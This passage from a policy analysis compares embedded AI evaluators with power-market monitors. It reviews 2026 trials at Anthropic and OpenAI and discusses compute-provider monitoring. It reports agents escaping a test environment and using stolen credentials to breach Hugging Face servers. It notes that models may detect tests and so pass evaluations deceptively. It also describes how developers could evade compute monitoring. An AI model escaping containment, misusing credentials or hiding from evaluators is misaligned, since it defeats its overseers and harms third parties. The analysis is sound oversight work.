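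The shortage of evaluators is more serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the supply of outside assessors as still fairly undeveloped, and continuous work at several companies would take evaluators away from other testing. Evaluators can use AI to do more of the reading, but the best tool available may be a model made by the company they are assessing. They would then need to check that it doesn't miss faults in models similar to itself.

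### Capture

Leicht acknowledges that evaluators who get on well with developers may be too lenient with them. He argues that this danger is greatest now, while developers can decide whether to let anyone in, and that evaluators could be tougher without risking their access once the government required their presence.

Requiring evaluations solves only part of the problem. Gujarat required pollution audits, but the auditors still misreported pollution when the factories chose and paid them. A requirement protects the profession, but a particular evaluator can still lose the work to someone more agreeable. A proposal from ARI, an American advocacy group, goes further. The government would accredit private verifiers and eventually assign one to each area of risk at each developer, and it could order extra examinations when it had cause for concern. This resembles the Texas arrangement and would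 remove the developer's choice of verifier, although the verifiers would then have a reason to please the government.

Other safeguards deal with personal ties. Apollo Research does not let staff evaluate a company in which they have a financial interest. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or, if there are too few to rotate, having colleagues who don't work at the developer review their findings. Review seems the better choice for now, because evaluators who have learned how a developer's systems work can stay.

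None of this stops evaluators and developers from sharing friends, former employers and assumptions about which risks matter. Few people are qualified to do the work, so a rule against hiring anyone with past ties would exclude many of the best candidates. Disclosing those ties is a realistic remedy, though a modest one.

### False reassurance

An evaluator's presence might persuade the public that a developer is safe even when the evaluator has checked very little. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, said in earlier guidance that the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe. Evaluators have since gained much better access, but models have also become better at detecting tests. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that this could let a deceptive model pass.

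In response, Apollo proposes giving evaluators deeper access, including to the model's internal computations, so that they can look for signs that it knows it is being tested. This should help, but the methods are still developing, and finding no such signs would not prove much. It seems safer for evaluators to avoid overall verdicts and list what they could not examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced an arrangement in which OpenAI agreed to let evaluators explain such limits publicly.

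This objection has the weakest answers. When PJM's monitor calls a market competitive, economists know roughly what it measured. A similar statement about an AI model would sound just as certain but have much weaker support.

The campaigner Gabriel Alfour argues, in the Torchbearer Community's summary, that warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. Market monitors can't make anyone act either, but they can take the matter to FERC. Alfour's objection is largely right for evaluators who have no such regulator. The main exception is when the developer wants to fix the fault. When METR found agents that Anthropic's software wasn't monitoring, Anthropic fixed the problem within a day.

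### What an AI monitor could do each day

Much of what a market monitor does could be adapted for the AI agents working inside a developer. The monitor would need a daily feed, which could draw on the records that Charnock and colleagues list:

| Daily record | What the monitor would learn |
|---|---|
| Models in internal use, and versions saved during training | Which systems it has to cover |
| Computing power that each group of agents used | Whether the logs leave out any work |
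| Agents' activity, and the share the monitoring software read | How complete the monitoring is |
| Flags raised, dismissed and reviewed, with times | Whether a person looked soon enough |
| Changes to agents' permissions and passwords | Which agents gained access to something new |

The first test would compare the agents' logs with the computing power they used. Suppose agents used 100,000 chip-hours in a day, the logs account for 96,000 of them, and the monitoring software read the logs for 95,000. The developer could truthfully report that it had monitored 99 percent of logged work, but the embedded monitor would calculate that the software covered only 95 percent of all work. This test depends on good records of computing power, which some developers keep more carefully than others.

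A second test would be to plant harmful actions among the agents' ordinary work and count how many the software catches. The people who handle serious alarms would need to know which actions were planted, but the software must not be able to identify them.

For the response, the monitor could borrow New York's two steps. In the conduct step, the monitor would check whether unmonitored work exceeded an agreed limit, such as 2 percent. In the impact step, it would check whether any of the agents involved could reach something critical, such as the files that make up an unreleased model. If the developer failed both steps, it would return those agents to the last set of permissions that it and the monitor had approved, which would correspond to the cost-based offer in a power auction. The developer would make the change and the monitor would check it, so that the monitor doesn't run the system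 it reports on.

The limits would be somewhat arbitrary at first. But restricting some agents for a day causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so a false alarm would do much less damage than a mistaken order to halt a major training run.

If the developer restored the wider permissions without closing the gap, the monitor would write a referral naming the claim or rule at issue, with the relevant logs, the developer's explanation and a list of what the monitor could not check. Charnock and colleagues would send most concerns through the company first. Under the power-market model, the monitor would send the referral straight to a regulator, as market monitors do with referrals about their own grid operators. In an emergency the monitor could phone, as Leicht suggests, and send the written referral the same day to create a record.

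The regulator should also receive the daily figures directly, as FERC does under Order No. 760. It would not need the models or their code, which would limit what a leak could reveal. Staff interviews and most alignment tests would not fit into a daily feed, so the monitor would have to conduct them separately and explain in its quarterly report how far its conclusions depended on judgment.

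## Trials of embedded evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

AI companies' trials in 2026 were much more limited than a permanent monitor with a daily data feed. In the earliest, one person spent three weeks inside one company. By November, a team from METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to host people from four organizations. These arrangements were voluntary, so each developer decided whom to admit and on what terms.

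### From reading reports to entering the building

METR was already reading documents that the public could see only in part. In February 2026 Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought several supporting claims were weak. It worried that the model might have recognized some tests as tests, and it pointed to minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed.

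Anthropic then sent METR a revised version, dated March 3. METR reviewed both versions and advised readers to use its review of the original, which lets outsiders see what METR objected to before Anthropic made any changes.

METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Using that evidence was sensible, but evaluators would not have it for a model that a company uses only internally.

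In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, including a gap in coverage that the company closed within a day. METR published some of the findings in its report on four companies.

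An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise. The placement therefore shows that an outsider can quickly find faults that a willing host has missed, but it provides little evidence of how a company would treat an evaluator investigating something the company preferred to keep quiet.

### A review of four companies

METR's review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered February 16 to March 16, relied on models and information that the companies supplied. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before they answer, and described how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving.

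METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, concluding that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

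In other ways the terms were weak. Any company could leave without explanation at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymize anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

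METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the design of the review, including the right to leave silently, and had made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a regulator would want such comparisons when deciding where to send its staff.

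Nothing suggests that METR reversed a conclusion to please a company. But METR could lose its access if a company simply declined to take part next time, so it has more reason to make these small concessions than a market monitor whose contract protects it from dismissal.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers to look for information they needed for a task.

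OpenAI asked METR to investigate. People from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. METR published a detailed report in late August.

The investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had far more material than they could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the records, so even reading them all without error would not have shown everything the agents did.

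Even so, the public got an outside account of the incident within weeks. FERC took almost three years to settle with JPMorgan, although it had to build a legal case and METR did not. The speed also depended on OpenAI disclosing the incident and choosing to invite investigators. METR had no power to start an investigation itself, so it would have had to wait if OpenAI had said nothing.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

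In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He presented them as a way to verify that developers follow the safety practices they describe, and he committed to an ongoing arrangement rather than another short visit. On September 12, Sam Altman pledged to give evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

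Later that month, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication.

Keeping a weakness confidential is reasonable if publishing it would help someone exploit it. Power market monitors also keep loopholes confidential at first, but FERC's staff hear about them at the same time as the grid operator and can ask why a loophole is still open.

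Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

OpenAI had also made commitments under the White House Accord, and it later presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling them. The AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) found this claim plausible in his newsletter commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But he noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise and feared that the company was retreating to a weaker commitment.

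Whether OpenAI kept its word depends largely on whether it is judged by the Accord or by Altman's promise. A company can meet the Accord by letting assessors examine selected subjects, but Altman had promised access like an employee's. In power markets, FERC and the courts settle such disputes by reading the tariff. Altman made his promise in a social media post, which is a poor substitute for a tariff.

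### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the competing accounts.

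OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it did not specify the violations or connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. In a later statement, which Chan reported, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

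The researchers published a four-page letter on October 8. They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to *The Information*, a technology publication. Each of them also gave a separate account of the dismissals:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
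- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it.
- Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

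These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Korbak could have had the job of talking to METR and still have broken a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Without the specific allegations, outsiders can't tell whether either happened.

In the 2007 dispute at PJM, FERC could at least demand evidence from both sides and publish its findings. OpenAI and its former employees have so far argued mostly through letters, posts and statements to reporters.

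The three researchers said the episode had made current employees afraid to speak, and they worried that OpenAI would use it to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals were evidence that the White House was wrong to rely on self-policing.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining employees now have a reason to be careful around evaluators. A written list of what employees may share, agreed before the evaluators arrive, would protect both the staff and the company's secrets better than leaving each employee to guess.

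### The agreements of November 16

OpenAI did not end its work with METR. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it announced agreements with METR and three other organizations:

| Organization | Task | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring records |
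| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The models' internal computations |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results | Versions saved during that run, records of the model's work, and monitoring records |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

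Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months. If all of them work full-time, that is about 100 person-weeks, over 30 times METR's March placement at Anthropic. It is still much less than in bank supervision, where 15 people working all year on one bank would put in 780 person-weeks.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments within the one OpenAI training run that the agreement covers. This freedom should help it find faults in that run that nobody at OpenAI thought to look for. METR has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring software.

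Goodfire's role is different because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The reported refusal supports Goodfire's independence, but helping a developer debug its training is different from overseeing the developer.

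Apollo has a milder version of this problem. It previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's methods for preventing scheming. That experience should make its team faster, but Apollo may also be examining models that its own advice helped shape.

### What Transluce may see and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of any of these contracts. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff get access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also run some of their own tests and tools.

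OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. PJM has a similar power over its monitor's analysts, but it must apply the standards it uses for its own staff.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Publishing this makes a refusal more embarrassing but does not override it, whereas a court could override a refusal in New York's power market.

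Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Refusing payment avoids the direct conflict of interest that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat. But OpenAI chose Transluce, and the two expect to do a larger assessment in early 2027, so Transluce has some reason to keep OpenAI happy.

Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the removals seriously affected its conclusions.

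The other restriction covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can investigate them but may not publish any results about them, even though internal use was the main reason for embedding evaluators.

The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, or raise them with the committee directly. Order No. 719 similarly made market monitors report to the grid operator's board. But a market monitor can also go to FERC, while the highest body Transluce can go to is a committee attached to the organization it is assessing.

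### Conversations with staff

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed known rules on conversations with employees. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo may talk to. NPR reported that if someone not on the list approaches an evaluator, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

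If an engineer mentioned that the monitoring software had failed for a weekend, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, the report could mention the refusal but not the failure.

The rule serves a purpose, because engineers can be wrong or out of date, and a company can later be held to a formal statement. But it also makes private conversations much less useful for problems that OpenAI would prefer not to confirm. An engineer who had seen the October dismissals might reasonably not want to start the process.

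Apollo agreed at the start to restrictions much like the one PJM's managers put on Bowring's questions in 2007, probably because it would not have gained access otherwise.

Apollo also negotiated useful protections. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards bad behavior and one on testing, internal use and detection. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

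### Cooling-off periods

OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually make a person wait before taking a job that could conflict with the one they are leaving. The wait would protect OpenAI's secrets if it applied to jobs at rival developers, and would protect the assessment if it applied to jobs at OpenAI.

FERC left such a rule out of Order No. 719, but AI needs one more than power markets do, because there are so few evaluators and developers can presumably pay them far more than a nonprofit can.

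### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

OpenAI argues that assessors get what each assessment needs. It says they can use some of the same resources as its own researchers, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

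The company also told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Starting with a limited program is not unreasonable for a company that had never hosted one like this.

Critics say the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

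The critics are right on the narrow question of access. Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's, even though it had good reason to present its agreement favorably.

It is harder to say whether this makes the assessments much worse. Checking whether training rewarded cheating requires a lot of training data but little knowledge of what staff say to each other. However, an evaluator who follows a list can miss a problem that someone recently mentioned in a message, and finding unlisted problems was a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. None of OpenAI's assessors has a mandate as broad as that of MISO's monitor.

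### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest placement so far was at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

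METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into a single score:

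| Measurement | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower number in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

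METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlighted METR's conclusion that it had seen no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

### The redacted evidence

Readers could not check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers.

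That explanation is stronger than an ordinary trade-secrecy claim. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was there to measure. Anthropic also let METR share its main conclusions about risk, which were unflattering to a company calling for a slower pace.

METR partly made up for the hidden material by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it said that much of what was hidden had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR found ambiguous.

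Some of that caution disappeared as the story spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by claiming that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could correct METR's number the way traders corrected the $16 billion estimate in Texas.

In a power market, FERC could rerun such a calculation from its own data feed. The nearest voluntary equivalent would be a second evaluator inside Anthropic, with the same data as METR and no duty to agree with it.

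### What the August report told the public

METR also used its access to check a report Anthropic had already published. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated that the speedup was less than twofold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

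The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would probably have imagined something like 1.5 and would not have guessed that the company thought it might already have passed 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. However, it thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

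This is the best example so far of what an embedded evaluator adds. Someone testing the finished model through an interface could not have learned how the private report was worded. METR could compare the two versions and publish the disagreement. But the comparison came more than two months after the report, and METR could not have ordered Anthropic to correct the report.

NPR reported that METR's findings on acceleration led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

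### Where other companies stood by December

At the start of December, most of the pledged work remained to be done. Transluce's pilot was due to finish in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months of work would end later. Neither trial had yet shown how OpenAI would respond to a report it disliked.

Anthropic had gone further in practice by hosting METR for a three-week exercise and an eleven-week assessment. But Amodei had promised an ongoing arrangement, and separate assessments would leave gaps when nobody was monitoring the company.

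Google and Meta had supplied models and information for METR's four-company review. That gave METR far more than a test of a released model would have, but every on-site placement that Charnock and colleagues describe was at Anthropic or OpenAI. Musk and Nadella had expressed support but had not made the kind of explicit commitment that Amodei and Altman made. METR tentatively planned to repeat the review in late 2026, which would at least show whether the same companies take part again.

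### How much a few voluntary trials can prove

A single trial can show that something is possible. In the March placement, an outsider found unknown faults in three weeks, and in the autumn one, the developer let an evaluator publish an awkward conclusion. These results also weaken the objection that embedding is too risky or disruptive for a company to consider.

The trials can't show how common such faults are, because companies that invite evaluators may be more careful than those that don't, or more eager for good publicity. The evaluators also looked at different things at each company, so nobody can add up their findings or use them to rank the companies.

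The trials also can't show whether evaluators change how developers behave between visits. The economists in Gujarat had a second group of factories for comparison, but there is no such group of AI developers. All the large developers were already changing their safeguards after the Hugging Face incident and the attention that followed.

Voluntary trials are least able to test what happens when an evaluator finds a reason to delay an important release. Bowring's relations with PJM broke down over several years of small disagreements, but the longest completed AI placement lasted eleven weeks, hardly enough time for a serious dispute to develop.

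The AI trials do compare well with power markets on payment, since METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI took no fee from their hosts. On most other terms, a market monitor under FERC has stronger rights:

| Term | Embedded evaluators in 2026 | Power market monitors under FERC |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | From six days to a planned four months | Continuous, often under contracts lasting years |
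| Information | Whatever the host agrees to provide | "Complete access" to the operator's market databases |
| Refused requests | At OpenAI, Transluce can appeal as far as a board committee | The monitor can accuse the operator of breaking its tariff |
| Staff | Apollo may speak freely only to people on an approved list | The tariff must give access to the operator's staff |
| Payment | None for METR at Anthropic or Transluce at OpenAI | The grid operator pays |
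| Choice of people | OpenAI must approve Transluce's team | PJM can vet analysts, but only by the standards it uses for its own staff |
| Public reports | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; OpenAI can request redactions | The operator may comment on drafts but not alter them |
| Ending the work | The host can decline to renew or repeat it | PJM needs FERC's agreement to end its monitor's contract; some operators do not |
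| Serious concerns | Transluce can go to executives or a board committee | The monitor refers suspected violations to FERC |
| Unwilling hosts | They can stay out | They must have a monitor |

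## Monitoring through compute providers

Training a frontier model requires a huge number of chips, and many developers rent theirs from compute providers, the closest thing AI has to grid operators. A monitor based at a provider could work mostly from billing and usage records. Developers can refuse to admit evaluators to their own companies, but they could not keep this monitor out.

However, these records show only how much a developer computed, and much of the danger from a model depends on how it behaves. They therefore cover less of what a monitor needs to know than a grid operator's records do.

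### The cloud company as intermediary

Governments have long required banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim proposed similar duties for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told American providers to report foreign customers who trained models that could be used maliciously. It also required developers to report their own training runs above 10^26 operations (single multiplications or additions).

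Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, wanted to cover American customers at the frontier as well, and gave providers four roles:

- securing models and data against theft
- keeping records of who used how much computing power
- verifying customers' identities and checking their work against what they had declared
- enforcing the rules by cutting off customers who broke them

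In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule covering cloud providers' foreign customers. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), it would have required providers to report the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses, along with the existence of the training run. President Trump revoked the related executive order in January 2025. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, wrote in June that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them.

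### A training run on the meter

Suppose a developer rents chips that can perform 10^15 operations per second but uses only 40 percent of that capacity, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

A provider can work backwards from its records to the size of the run. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula:

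operations = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Here that is 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.5 million × 100,000 = 10^26.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Customer account | Name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses |
| Billing | 100,000 chips for 29 days |
| Power | About 105 megawatts for the servers alone |
| Network | Heavy, regular traffic between servers, and little with the outside internet |
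| Chip utilization | A fairly steady 40 percent, if the provider collects this |

The power figure assumes servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each server draws up to 8.4 kilowatts in training, according to tests cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

Customers can't easily falsify the number of chips or the hours, because the provider controls both. Utilization is less certain. A provider that assumed 30 percent utilization would estimate this run at 7.5 × 10^25 operations, below the old reporting threshold, while one that assumed 50 percent would estimate 1.25 × 10^26, above it. A limit set in chip-hours would avoid this problem, but someone would have to revise it for every new generation of chips.

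Compute providers normally cannot see a developer's code or training data, how its model behaves, or what the model is for. Their meter readings would be the same whether the developer was training a model to design medicines or to write malware.

### Splitting the run across four providers

A developer that wanted to avoid a 10^26 limit could rent 25,000 chips from each of four providers. If the split cost nothing in efficiency, the records would look like this:

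| | Each provider | A monitor with all four providers' records |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Chip-hours | 17 million | 69 million |
| Operations | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Reaches the limit | No | Yes |

Bank customers do the same thing when they break up a large deposit to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, set out a way to catch it:

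1. Providers report every job above a much lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, to a central body, with a code that identifies the customer.
2. The central body adds up the jobs that each customer ran one after another.
3. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged a lot of data.
4. It flags the customer for inspection if the total reaches the limit, or if the combined speed would be enough to complete a frontier run within three or four years.

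Each quarter of the example run is 25 times the lower threshold, so all four would reach the monitor. The developer would have to split the run into more than 100 pieces to keep each one below that threshold.

The data exchange could also expose the developer. Groups of chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates, usually after every step. Methods that exchange updates less often make it more practical to split a run across providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model trained over the internet, whose groups synchronized only every 38 minutes. At that pace, the four groups in the example would synchronize about 1,100 times. If each update were two terabytes, which is plausible for a model with a trillion parameters, every provider would see about 2,200 terabytes leave its network, which would be very unusual for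 a training run.

A training run that moves from one provider to the next is harder to recognize. The developer could use 100,000 chips at each of four providers for a week and transfer the partly trained model three times, which might mean moving only a few terabytes. The monitor would then have to add up all of the developer's computing, including unrelated jobs, so a flag is only a reason to ask the developer questions.

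The speed test would also flag many innocent customers. Finishing the example run in three years takes only about 2,600 chips, and plenty of companies presumably rent that many for ordinary work. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer runs. They tested their method by reasoning through ways to evade it, not by applying it to providers' records. They identify one way to defeat it. If developers learn to train the parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end, there will be little traffic to detect.

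### Finding out who the customer is

None of this works if the four accounts belong to four shell companies. Egan and Heim expected each provider to notice when one customer posed as several, but a provider can check only its own customers. The monitor needs every provider to use the same code for the same owner, so someone has to trace each account to the people who control it.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how this could work for buyers of exported chips, and later for cloud customers. In high-risk cases, the seller would collect the buyer's ownership structure, the names of its executives and its intended use, and screen them against sanctions lists. Accredited auditors could check that sellers had done so. For the cloud, providers would report each large customer's total computing use twice a year and share information with one another, much as banks do to detect fraud.

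They rate such audits of computing use as only moderately effective, because a sophisticated customer can still evade them. A front company, for example, can choose a line of business that explains its need for chips. Reports every six months would also be too slow to stop a 29-day run, although they could reveal it afterwards.

### Telling training from other work

Customers also rent chips to run finished models (inference) and for work unrelated to AI. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited software that distinguished between types of AI workload with 95 percent accuracy, but they warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

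Three studies from 2026 did better, using different measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, memory use and power. The software identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work, so a provider that checked 10,000 such jobs would get some 300 false alarms. Checking only customers with thousands of chips would remove most of these. The tests used at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than 100,000.

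Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used measurements of the power going into a single chip to distinguish training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. After they prepared their detector for attempts to disguise training, it caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the four disguises they tried. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) applies this kind of measurement to checking whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared, which is what a monitor would usually want to know.

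A probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data center. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked at the whole building's power supply instead. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time.

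An operator can obscure this rhythm by varying how much work the chips do in each step. The best disguise hid up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87 percent of the runs. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so in small-scale tests the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model. If that held at the frontier, the 29-day run would take between 56 and 106 days.

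These results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off their detector. All of these methods may also have difficulty recognizing reinforcement learning as training, because the model spends much of that time generating answers to be graded, which looks a lot like inference.

### Reports from the chips themselves

If the monitor doesn't trust the provider's records, the chips could produce their own. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that issue digitally signed certificates stating the amount and type of computation they have done.

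*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Providers' billing records are usable now, but secure metering on the chip still needs research. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and someone with control of the chip's basic software could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A monitor that started work in 2027 would therefore have to rely on billing records, power use and network traffic.

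### Developers that own their data centers

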